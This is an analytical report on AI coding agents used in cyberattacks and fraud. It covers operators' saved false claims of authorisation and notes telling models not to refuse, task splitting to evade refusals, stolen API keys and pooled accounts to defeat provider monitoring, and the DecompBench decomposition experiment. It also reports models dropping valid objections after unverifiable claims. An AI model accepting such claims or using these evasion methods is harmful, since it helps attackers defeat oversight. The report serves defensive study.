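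Anthropic's September card reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify. More text about the requester could make a thief's request more convincing to a model like that.

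## What files recovered from attackers show

An attacker's computer can often show what the attacker's own software sends to a model, which product guides can't. Coding agents save records on the machine where they run, including prompts, saved instructions and sometimes whole conversations. Security researchers have found some of those machines open to the internet. A few attackers hid the goal from their models, but many more let the model see it and lied about having permission.

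### Where the files come from

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, published a study of records left behind by about a dozen operations. The records include prompt logs, instruction files and agents' saved memories from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Some operators were writing malicious software, some were running frauds or spam campaigns, and some were looking for software flaws, possibly with permission.

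The study relies on files that hackers exposed by accident, so it overrepresents careless operators and misses groups that lock their servers. Careless operators may also be more likely to write down what they are doing, or to try a crude lie before a subtle one, so both habits are probably less common among attackers in general than in these files.

The recovered files are also incomplete. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined another operator's exposed server and found settings for Codex but no Codex conversations. The operator had set Codex to limit the storage of responses, though this setting does not affect the safety records that OpenAI keeps. In one of its most detailed cases, Talos had the operator's instructions and finished tools but no conversation either. The study gives no count of operators or requests, so readers can't calculate a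 refusal rate from it.

The operators wrote the recovered files for their own use and had no reason to mislead an investigator, though they did have reasons to mislead the model.

### Saved claims of permission

Talos found few elaborate tricks. Operators commonly claimed that they owned the target, or that the work was part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Operators who make such claims misrepresent whether the work is legitimate but do not hide its goal.

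One operator, probably a Russian speaker, saved a note in the model's memory claiming that the operator was a professional security tester and that every target had been approved in advance. The note also instructed the model not to refuse or question the operator's intentions. Because the note carried over to each new session, the operator didn't have to argue the claim again. The operator's main project was a chatbot for cheating people out of money, mostly cryptocurrency, and the operator instructed it never to reveal that it was an AI.

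Talos considers the note more durable than persuading a model one prompt at a time. It saves effort, but the study reports no comparison with sessions that lacked it, so the note's effect on the model's answers is unknown. The note was also odd because its claim covered any target the operator might choose, whereas a contract for a real security test names systems and sets limits. CloudSEK, another security company, describes an operator who reused one template, falsely claiming an authorised test, to instruct several coding agents.

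The same kind of file also appears in work that looks legitimate. One workspace in the Talos collection was built around a private bug bounty programme run through the company Bugcrowd. Its instruction file listed the hosts the researcher could test, the domains that were off limits, the kinds of flaw the programme excluded, and payments from $100 to $1,600. It also limited the model to tests that don't involve logging in. The model cooperated without objection, and the workspace held more than 40 catalogued findings, each with its evidence and a draft report.

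Both files claim permission, and a model can verify neither claim from the text alone. But the bug-bounty file lists the hosts that may be tested, so a model could tell that a request to test any other host contradicts it. The fraud operator's note sets no limits that a request could contradict. Bugcrowd or another outside party could also check the list. An attacker could copy a real programme's rules, but the model could then see that a request to attack anyone else broke them.

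### Purposes written down openly

A French-speaking operator built software to steal credentials from websites through React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software. The operator's instruction file described a pipeline that extracts credentials from exposed files, checks that they work, and copies the source code they protect. It named 13 services that host source code. It also recorded progress, including 179 keys already collected for one bulk-mail service and a source list of 90 million web addresses.

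This file disclosed the goal to any model that read it. The scale also suggested that the work was not legitimate, because a single client is unlikely to own 90 million addresses.

A separate settings file listed 121 patterns of commands that the agent could run without asking for approval, including some that tested credentials against live services. This removed little protection, since the person who would have reviewed each command was the thief, but it let the work continue with less of the thief's attention. Settings like these control the harness, and Talos doesn't say whether the model also read them.

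This is the only case without a recovered conversation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model objected while helping to build the tools. The operator's target list contained 9,180 hosts, and file names suggest that the tools collected data from 54 of them.

A Spanish-speaking operator was even more explicit, with configuration files that gave the agent the identity of a criminal hacker and included material on draining cryptocurrency wallets. When the operator asked it to look for flaws in an app that runs inside the messaging service Telegram, the model objected. The operator spent a long time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model, which worked quickly. In at least one case, the agent copied an app's database containing records of more than 1,300 users. The explicit configuration may have prompted the first model's objections, though the requests alone could have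 been enough.

### When the evidence was in the context

A model may notice evidence of a harmful purpose and then disregard it. One operator used a model as the main developer of a bulk-mail system that could handle tens of millions of records. The system sent real messages to old addresses to find out which ones still worked. The messages announced changes to the recipient's account at a site called Tubely.

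The model objected at first. One set of addresses carried the name of BigBasket, an Indian online grocer, and the model pointed out that BigBasket's users had not signed up with Tubely. It called the mailing "phishing-adjacent". The operator argued with it about the law, and the model partly conceded but kept its main objection. Then the operator claimed that Tubely had once had about 50 million users and presented the addresses as belonging to them. The model accepted this and said that "the ethical question evaporates".

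It also came up with an innocent explanation for the data sets' names, suggesting that they were only labels an internal team had given to batches of exported records. Elsewhere the operator had described the data sets as separate audiences, including 20 million records of BigBasket shoppers. Talos also found public complaints from 2009 to 2011 that Tubely had harvested its users' address books and sent invitations to people who had never joined.

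The model had read the names and drawn a sensible conclusion from them, then dropped that conclusion after one claim it couldn't verify. Splitting the work did not contribute to this reversal. The model may not have had the operator's other descriptions, which could come from different sessions, and it apparently did not look into Tubely's past.

A similar problem appears in two long sessions run by a Chinese-speaking operator, which together included more than 4,200 tool actions. The operator described the work as a hacking competition, but the targets appeared to be live services, including platforms that carry surveillance-camera feeds. The agent found recordings that ran for almost a day. Despite this evidence against the operator's description, it went on to build a player for the streams.

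In another case, an operator asked for a tool that could flood a home network with traffic, supposedly to test its defences, and the model built one after some questions about the target. The operator then mentioned Android TVs, nearly 2,000 of which the operator already seemed to control. The model objected repeatedly, but it had already delivered the basic tool. The retailer's report-writing call has the same weakness, because it comes last and any evidence it contains arrives too late.

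Separate sessions can also lead to inconsistent decisions. In a Brazilian operator's 64 sessions, the model refused to run one attack on a live website without written authorisation and declined to make a fake staff form for collecting passwords. In other sessions, the operator briefly claimed to own the site or server, and password attacks followed. The operator once acknowledged that a shared server did not belong to the target, and later had the agent test passwords on it. Talos doesn't say whether both happened in one session. If they didn't, anyone reading all the sessions could see the contradiction, but the model may not have had the earlier acknowledgement in its context when it tested the passwords.

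### Hephaestus and the divided plan

Talos reports that several operators spread risky work over separate sessions and files. The most thorough system is Hephaestus, an automated intrusion framework that the company Oasis Security has also analysed, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*. It ran several campaigns over several months and could take an intrusion from first reconnaissance to lasting access without human action.

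Hephaestus had more than a dozen specialised agents. Some did early scouting, and others handled particular kinds of system, such as cloud services. Fifteen numbered playbooks each covered one stage of the work, and no agent had the full objective. The operators also favoured neutral language in the agents' instructions. Talos found a series of successful compromises, mostly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that any model had objected.

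Here the plan was in the framework, as in the script-planned design, and each model received a stage of it. Anyone who had the whole folder could see the plan, because the playbooks together cover the intrusion from start to finish.

Talos calls the division of work the core evasion technique and reasons that safeguards judge each request on its own. That fits the structure of the system, but the files don't establish that dividing the work prevented refusals. The study doesn't name the models that Hephaestus used, and it notes that uncensored local models have no safeguards. If the framework ran on one of those, dividing the work made no difference to refusals. The neutral language and the framework's resemblance to software that legitimate testers use may each have mattered as much as the division. Nick Biasini of Talos mentioned that resemblance to Axios as a general difficulty for models.

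### BOSSAI and the models that refused

Commercial models behaved differently in a case that the security company Acronis published in November. *BOSSAI* describes a lone operator in Taiwan who used a system of 12 AI agents to target hundreds of organisations, including emergency services, banks and universities, in 11 countries. Nine of the agents were active during the period Acronis examined, according to Lagonsin (2026), *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks*.

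The evidence came from the operator's own server, which at first looked like a badly configured development machine. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations and the operator's command history. The agents collected data from, or gained access to, about ten organisations. They took emergency dispatch records with street-level locations from seven districts of Taipei.

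Acronis reports that commercial models helped build the infrastructure but resisted every prompt aimed at finding or exploiting a weakness. Several models required proof that the work was legal and refused when the operator provided none. Chinese open models also refused, and responded with lectures on the law. The Hacker News makes a slightly weaker claim, that commercial models mostly refused to help with attacks.

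The operator fell back on locally run models whose safety training had been removed. These models were less dependable. Some agents invented flaws or mistook failed tests for successes, and in one testing tool more than half of the findings rated high or critical were false, Lagonsin reports. The agents also couldn't communicate directly, so the operator often pasted one agent's report into another.

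Models may have helped with the infrastructure because they could not tell what it was for. Setting up a server for an attack looks much like setting up any other server, so a model given only that task may have no reason to object. The refusals in BOSSAI came at the stage where a single request made the operator's aim clear.

### What could explain the difference

Hephaestus and BOSSAI each had a dozen or more agents, so the number of agents can't explain the different responses. One likely factor is how much each request revealed, since dividing a system into roles hides little if the individual requests still describe an attack. Hephaestus gave each agent a narrow stage of the work, described in neutral language. BOSSAI's operator asked commercial models for help with attacks, and the reports pasted between agents would have carried targets and earlier findings into the next agent's context.

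A false claim of permission could also have changed the outcome. BOSSAI's operator supplied no proof, and Acronis says it isn't clear what the models would have done with a forged letter of engagement. Several operators in the Talos study got help after offering much less. But when an apparent novice in that study asked for a test of one company's systems, the model requested the address of a bug-bounty programme or a written scope. In another exchange, a model agreed to confirm flaws by reading data but refused to change anything on a live system, whether or not the work was for a bounty.

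The models may have differed, since the two investigations appeared three months apart and the attackers used a variety of products. A newer or stricter model could respond differently to the same request. Neither investigation was an experiment, and only a test that gives one model the same job both whole and in pieces could separate the effect of splitting the job from other factors.

The two investigations also differ less than their summaries suggest. Talos concludes that safeguards gave little protection, but in its own cases the models' responses ranged from almost no objection to persistent refusal.

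The cases differ more in what refusals achieved. In the Telegram case, the uncensored replacement was quick and effective, which supports Talos's view that refusals accomplished little. In BOSSAI, the replacements created extra work and errors. Refusals hinder attackers most when the available substitutes are poor, so they may hinder them less as uncensored models improve.

### What saved instructions reveal

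The recovered files differ in what they gave a model about the goal and about permission.

| Saved text | Goal | Permission | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud operator's memory | Security testing, which was a cover for fraud | A claim covering every target | The model helped with a scam chatbot |
| Credential thief's instruction file | Stated openly | None reported | No conversation recovered, but the model helped build the tools |
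| Telegram operator's configuration | Stated openly | None reported | One model pushed back and an uncensored one complied |
| Bug-bounty workspace | Finding and reporting flaws for payment | Named hosts and exclusions | The model cooperated |
| Hephaestus playbooks | One stage in each | None reported | Little or no sign of refusal |

An instruction file included in every session can help investigators as well as attackers. Suppose the credential thief asked a model to fix a small error in a program that sorts text. The request would look harmless by itself, but it would normally arrive with the instruction file, which describes the theft. A monitor could recognise the purpose from that one call, without piecing together the rest of the campaign.

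Saved text could also help link sessions to one another, since the same unusual paragraphs may recur in many of them. This would be useful when account records are misleading. Axios reports that some operators in the Talos collection appeared to be using stolen company accounts. In those cases, the account holder's name would point to a victim. A shared template is weaker evidence of a link, because unrelated people can copy it.

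An attacker can respond by leaving the purpose out of the file, but the agents may then pass over targets the operator would want. BOSSAI's operator gave the agents wide freedom and told them not to ask for help. Lagonsin reports that during a search connected with Mexico, one agent found a Honduran military host and dropped it as outside the scope of its task. Acronis considers the host a potentially lucrative target that the operator lost. One incident with unreliable agents proves little, but an agent that hasn't been told what its operator wants has to guess when it finds something unexpected. Hephaestus relied instead on detailed playbooks, which someone had to prepare and which anyone who found them could read.

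Other attackers keep the shared information in a folder. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, describes a system called SecFlow that investigators found through five open directories. SecFlow followed a master instruction file that set fixed stages for each target, from reconnaissance to a final report, and specialist workers could read what earlier workers had found. But one worker's unsupported claim of a successful break-in also entered the record, and later workers kept getting assignments based on it even though more than 27 follow-up tests had failed.

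SecFlow could switch between Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek models without changing how it handed out tasks. Each company whose models it used may therefore have received only part of the campaign, while the operator kept the targets, instructions and results together in their own folders.

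## What AI companies' own monitoring has found

An AI provider receives the requests that an attacker's software sends to its models, though it can't open the attacker's files. Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have used their records to describe dozens of operations, including some in which individual requests looked harmless.

### What a provider can and cannot see

A provider usually has an email address, payment method, network address and time for each request, along with its text. These details can connect accounts to one another or to an outside group, even if their requests share no wording.

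In two cases, OpenAI's evidence linking accounts to phishing or criminal groups came from outside the conversations. In the first, OpenAI (2025) banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry. Someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address registered to at least one account. In the second, described in *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI tied accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of the work in a Telegram channel.

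A provider's records don't show what an attacker does with other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Anthropic investigated a fraud ring that ran fake dating apps and used other companies' models for everything except the conversations. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies, which might otherwise have seen only the less revealing part of the operation.

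Models that attackers run themselves send nothing to a provider. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that UNC6508, an allegedly China-linked group, is suspected of running freely downloadable models inside cloud systems it had broken into. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, detection then depended more on the victim's own security controls.

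Providers also delete most customer data after a set period, and they have agreements with some business customers to keep almost none. If a campaign lasts for months, the records of its first steps may be gone before anyone becomes suspicious.

### How Anthropic noticed the 2025 espionage campaign

The intruders who told Claude it was doing defensive testing belonged to a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. They targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

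Claude was the system's planning model. It broke attacks into tasks for subagents, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking credentials, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers' script recorded the state of the attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results. People approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to breaking in.

Anthropic says that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but it doesn't say which signal. It reports thousands of requests at the peak, with several operations per second, which is too fast for a person typing. Claude also received far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to someone.

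These patterns appear only across many calls, so wording each task innocently would not remove them. But by themselves they are evidence of automation, not theft. In its shorter account, Anthropic says it first detected "suspicious activity", which later investigation determined to be espionage. The company took ten days to map the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them.

The timing of the group's activity also helped to suggest who was responsible. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, discussed the usage logs in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. They showed that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein's other evidence included overlaps with the infrastructure of known groups.

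Claude kept running notes in this campaign on the services it had discovered, the credentials and data it had taken, and the progress of the attack. The operators used these notes to resume work after interruptions. A call that loaded the notes would have contained much of the campaign, so Anthropic's description of the work as innocent-looking pieces fits the subagents' tasks better than the system as a whole.

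The report drew criticism because it included no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as an attacker's network addresses, that help other organisations look for the same intruder. Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without them, defenders could not tell whether they had been victims too. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained no actionable intelligence. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that had agreements to exchange such information.

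Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, complained that the report left out prompts, code samples and failures, according to CyberScoop. Her objection matters more for the question of hidden purpose, because without the prompts outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim that the individual tasks looked legitimate. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists attackers' addresses and domains for several cases, which help a company search its own network but don't show what a subagent was told.

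### Plans saved in memory and workflow files

In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortion operation, GTG-2002, in which a criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The operator's instruction file contained a cover story about authorised security testing, along with attack methods and guidance on which targets to prioritise. Each time the harness loaded the file, Claude therefore received reasons to doubt the story. People directed these intrusions much more closely than they did GTG-1002's.

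GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that probably worked from Changsha, used an AI model to plan its campaign. According to Anthropic, a lead agent divided scouting and post-intrusion work among many subagents running in parallel. The group saved target lists, stolen credentials, progress records and standing instructions between sessions, so a new session could continue where the last one stopped. The group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations.

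This arrangement hides little from the provider, because if the harness loads a saved list of targets and stolen credentials into a request, that list is strong evidence of theft. The group could have kept its memory out of Claude's context, but its agents would then have lost track of the campaign. Some of the agents were explicitly instructed to use the project's memory.

GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage group, gave Claude more of its directions in packaged instructions called skills. Claude Code workflows driven by these skills registered domains, set up phishing servers, sent the emails and checked for successful compromises. The human operator stepped in mainly to edit the skills. Other agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, many in Ukraine.

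A monitor that looks for a person's follow-up questions or reactions to a refusal may find almost nothing in a workflow like this. The operator's intentions are in the skill files, which reach the provider when Claude Code loads them. A change to a skill may be one of the few times the provider receives new writing from the operator, and comparing versions could show what the operator wanted to fix.

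The same report describes influence operations that reused files of political doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, which would help link those sessions to each other. One operation ran about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. Anthropic traced the sites to a single account partly because they shared hosting.

### Stolen keys and pooled accounts

An API key is a secret code that software sends with each request so that the provider knows which customer to bill. Linking requests by account assumes that everything sent with a customer's key comes from that customer, which is not true if a thief has copied the key and is using it.

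The clearest example is GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist searched public software packages for exposed keys and rotated requests among the ones that worked, which mixed the attack's traffic with the key owners' own. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys and breached at least 14 of its 42 targets.

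When attackers use stolen keys, requests from a single campaign appear under several customers' names, so each account contains only a fraction of the evidence. Each account also contains the owner's ordinary work, which can make the malicious requests look like a small anomaly in a long, legitimate history. If the provider bans the account, it also cuts off the customer whose key was stolen.

Anthropic still recognised the activity as one campaign, though it doesn't explain how. The requests probably had much in common, because the hacktivist used the same framework and pursued the same political targets with every key.

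Other attackers steal keys during an intrusion. Criminals Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group switched their own work to keys they had stolen from victims, and used one of them for about three weeks. Anthropic says the keys came from customers' systems, not its own. Demand for stolen access seems to be rising. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that marketplace prices for compromised credentials more than doubled in 2026.

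Attackers can also spread work over accounts they opened themselves. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes software that pools many accounts, from several AI companies, behind one connection. Other tools register accounts automatically and bypass the checks meant to stop this. Google suggests that providers look for the network traces of the pooling software, since an attacker can replace an account more easily than the system that manages it.

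Pooling can also make unrelated people look like one customer. Anthropic found that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, while those customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. Anyone who treated such an account as one person would have attributed an engineer's code and another customer's surveillance work to the same person.

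| What connects the requests | How attackers weaken it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account or key | Use many accounts or stolen keys | One account may serve many strangers |
| Email and payment details | Use disposable addresses and virtual or stolen cards | The details may belong to a victim |
| Network address | Send traffic through relays or household connections | Unrelated customers may share a relay |
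| Repeated instructions | Rewrite them for each session | Many people download the same public framework |
| Names of targets | Keep them out of requests where possible | The target's own staff and hired testers use them too |

Attackers would have the most trouble hiding the names of targets, because their agents usually need them. If machine names from the same retailer appear under four unrelated customers' API keys, the provider has reason to investigate, regardless of what each request contains. To notice the overlap, the provider has to search across customers, which is more intrusive than checking one account.

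### Summaries of many sessions

Some providers use models to summarise sessions for their investigators. In early 2025, Anthropic published a method called hierarchical summarisation while preparing to monitor agents that operate a computer through its screen. Models summarise each interaction, then summarise those summaries to describe the overall pattern of use. People review the patterns that look harmful. The method is meant to catch cases such as click farms, where the clicks are suspicious only in aggregate.

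For the retailer's six fragments, the first round might produce six lines such as "sorted a list of servers" and "checked some logins". The second round could show that someone was examining a network, but not whether the retailer had agreed to it.

The method can lose evidence at each level. If the first summary records "reviewed a settings file" but leaves out whose file it was, the next level cannot connect it with other work on the same retailer. The system must also group the summaries for the second round. If it groups them by account, the fragments from a thief who uses six stolen keys will stay separate.

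Clio, a tool Anthropic introduced in 2024, groups similar conversations even when they come from different accounts. Anthropic reported that Clio exposed a network of automated accounts using similarly built prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules. But the accounts were all doing the same thing, which makes them easier to group than an intrusion whose stages have little in common.

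These are examples of success and don't give error rates. Laboratory tests are better evidence of monitors' accuracy because the researchers know which runs were malicious.

Anthropic has since begun developing signals specific to agent activity. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) lists three: long chains of steps carried out without a person, decisions by a model about where to go next inside a network, and the use of attack tools through MCP servers. The paper also describes a programme that addresses legitimacy directly by verifying people who do defensive security work.

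### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues also examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only banned accounts for which the company had enough detail about what the users did. For each account, the team summarized the activity and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

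The team then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts: the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Because the parts are added rather than multiplied, someone who built working malware still gets a substantial score even if investigators found no victim.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts at medium risk or higher, first six months | 33.5% |
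| Accounts at medium risk or higher, second six months | 56.1% |
| Accounts that used a model to develop malware | 67% |
| Accounts that used a model to move through a victim's network | 6.5% |
| Median number of techniques per account | 16 |
| Accounts that misused Claude Code | 80% |

Technical skill predicted risk only weakly. After the team removed skill from the risk score, the correlation between skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation for the number of techniques was similar, at 0.27. Whether someone used a chat window, Claude Code or the programming interface made no measurable difference to risk.

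Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration, more than skill, now separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest. Their main example is GTG-1002, which scored 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from those accounts because its system chained the techniques together with little human help.

The figures show that skill and variety are poor guides to Anthropic's risk score, but they give less support to the conclusion about orchestration. ATT&CK has no entries for orchestration, as the team notes, so the team could not compare how often high-scoring and low-scoring accounts among the 832 used it. The case for orchestration rests mostly on GTG-1002 and the team's knowledge of other investigations.

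Movement through a victim's network was the strongest marker the team could count. The 54 accounts that used a model for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which gives more weight to such hands-on techniques.

The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% is similarly uncertain. The team acknowledges that better detection may have contributed, but it also found more requests for work inside networks, including an 8.9% rise in searches for user accounts, which suggests that at least some of the change was real.

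The study also counts by account and uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, so a campaign spread over five accounts could appear as five minor offenders. If orchestration is what makes an attacker dangerous, this method is most likely to underrate the most carefully divided campaigns.

### What Google and OpenAI add

Google also has evidence from its Mandiant division, which investigates break-ins for the victims. In one case from Google's September 2026 report, a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a multi-agent framework there, made up of a coding chatbot, a prompt, agent instructions and prepared playbooks. SiliconANGLE reports that the framework compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Its traffic came from the victim's own network addresses, so it looked legitimate to outsiders.

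Investigators who examine a victim's systems can learn things a model provider can't, because they can ask the owner whether anyone had permission and may recover the playbooks that contain the plan. But they arrive after the damage is done, and only where someone has noticed a break-in.

Google also disabled the assets of an allegedly China-linked espionage group while it was still trying to build a framework for automated intrusions, which it had used Gemini to design. Anyone who asks a model to help write such a framework has to describe what the framework should do. Attackers can avoid revealing this to the model by writing the framework themselves or downloading one. Several groups in Anthropic's September report used public frameworks.

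In September, Google said it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026) describes a November report in which the company now says that attackers use autonomous frameworks to study software updates, work out which flaw each one fixed and build an attack that exploits it. Google still assumes at least one human operator in its new threat level.

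OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has less on divided intrusions. Its case studies are mostly about scams and covert influence campaigns, though they do support the point about partial views. OpenAI had already reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was increasingly finding attackers who appeared to use several models, including a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator.

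### Campaigns that nobody caught

All these reports cover only campaigns the companies found. Nobody knows what share they missed, because a provider can count the accounts it banned but doesn't know how many malicious accounts there were in total. Anthropic also says the cases it publishes are its most notable and novel, not typical misuse.

The campaigns that AI providers miss probably differ from the ones they report. GTG-1002 sent requests at a rate no person could match, and a slower campaign with fewer targets would have given Anthropic less to notice. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state-backed group that wanted to stay hidden would probably build its own system instead of using Claude. If so, providers' reports overrepresent attackers who don't mind being seen or who need the best commercial models enough to risk detection.

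Some detections depend on outsiders. Anthropic first identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the All Eyes on Wagner project. The operation had been using its account to produce material for daily radio broadcasts.

A lack of reported cases is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on its Fable and Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and it credits their stronger safeguards. Some evidence supports this. Employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, who were trying to copy Claude's hacking abilities, gave up on Fable and switched to an older model because they thought its safeguards were weaker. But Anthropic would also have found nothing if a campaign had got past both the safeguards and the monitors.

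Researchers could estimate the share of campaigns that monitoring misses if they had a sample of campaigns found by other means. They could start with the servers that attackers left open to the internet. For each server, the AI provider could check whether it had flagged the accounts involved before being told about the server. Careless attackers would be overrepresented in this sample, so the estimate would probably be too low.

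## Experiments that compare whole tasks with fragments

Experiments can show what a model would have done if the attacker had asked for the whole job at once, which neither the attacker's files nor the provider's records reveal. Researchers give an agent a harmful task in a single request and record whether it refuses and how much of the harm it carries out. Then they reset the test system and give the same agent the same task in pieces, clearing its context after each one. In the retailer's case, they would first ask openly for the customer data to be stolen, then send the six fragments separately.

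### The DecompBench test

The most direct test of this kind is DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks introduced in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026). The tasks take place in a simulated company with a database, a code repository, file storage and a chat system. An agent might have to falsify an audit log, alter invoices or copy out documents. In about one task in nine, it also has to deal with colleagues played by a model. The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand, used software and a model to generate the tasks from them, and checked the results themselves. GPT-4o, which had written the task descriptions, then divided each task into three to nine pieces, six on average.

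In the divided version, the agent started every piece with an empty conversation. Only the files and database entries it had left in the company's systems carried over from earlier pieces. Clearing the history imitates an attacker who sends each piece from a different account.

The scoring depends mainly on what changed in the company. Each task has a list of checks, such as whether a particular row is now in the database, and a task counts as completed only if it passes all of them. Three-quarters of the checks are fixed rules. The others rely at least partly on a model to judge, for example, whether a forged document is convincing. That model agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample. A divided task counts as refused if the agent declined any piece.

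The table gives the results as percentages of the 253 tasks.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, divided | Completed, whole | Completed, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
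| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Six of the seven agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the divided ones. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks, compared with 42.7% to 68.3% of the divided ones. The seventh, a small open model called Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused fewer than a quarter of the whole tasks, so dividing them had fewer refusals to eliminate. The three smaller agents ran three times each and the other four once, but the variation between runs was far smaller than the drop in refusals.

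The researchers tested how harmful the pieces looked by showing all 1,522, one at a time, to three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. On average, the guard models labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of the pieces harmless. A human reviewer agreed with 95% to 99% of the labels in a sample of 150, depending on the guard model.

The agents' refusals roughly fit those labels. If refusals were spread evenly across the pieces, GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate of 16.6% per task would mean it declined about 3% of pieces, close to the share the guard models flagged. The drop therefore seems to reflect the content of the pieces more than the agents becoming less cautious.

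Claude Opus 5 refused 96.4% of the whole tasks and completed none, but 13.7% of the individual checks still passed. Either the model did some of the work before refusing, or some checks pass even when nobody has touched the system.

### Why many divided tasks still failed

Claude Opus 5 left 57% of the divided tasks incomplete, and it had refused a piece in only about a quarter of those. Across the seven agents, refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of the incomplete divided tasks. In the rest of the incomplete tasks, the agent tried to do the work but sent malformed commands, failed to find the right table or entered the wrong values.

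Dividing the work causes some of these mistakes. In one task, the agent had to get information from several colleagues in turn. It misread one reply and passed on the wrong value, which every later subtask then used, and the agent reported success throughout. An agent with the whole conversation in its context could at least have checked the original reply. When GPT-5-mini failed through error, its first mistake came in the last third of the sequence 57% of the time.

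A more capable model should make fewer of these errors. If the agents had completed every divided task they didn't refuse, the completion rate would have been 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 85% for Claude Opus 5 and more than 90% for the other five models. Errors currently stop more divided attacks than refusals do, and developers are working to reduce errors for their ordinary customers.

In the table, more capable models don't always complete more of the divided tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused more of them than the older GPT-5 and completed fewer, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both completed fewer than the small closed models. Refusals explain only part of this, since GPT-5.6 Sol refused 11 percentage points more of the divided tasks than GPT-5-mini but completed 20 points fewer. After reading some of the runs, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed the failures to overthinking. That diagnosis is loose,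 and because only explicit refusals were counted, an agent that held back without saying so would look the same in the results as one that got confused.

Extra reasoning does not always hinder harmful work. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) describes tests of coding agents that control robots, in which no model refused anything. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 72% of cases at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort. Those tasks were not divided, and some involved instructions planted by a third party, so the figures can't be compared with DecompBench's. They are still a reason not to rely on overthinking as a safeguard.

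DecompBench also gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model without its safety training. The model completed none of them, although it never refused. This shows that a weak model is not enough for these tasks even if it never refuses. However, DecompBench did not test a large uncensored model, which a well-equipped attacker would use.

### A smaller drop in MT-AgentRisk

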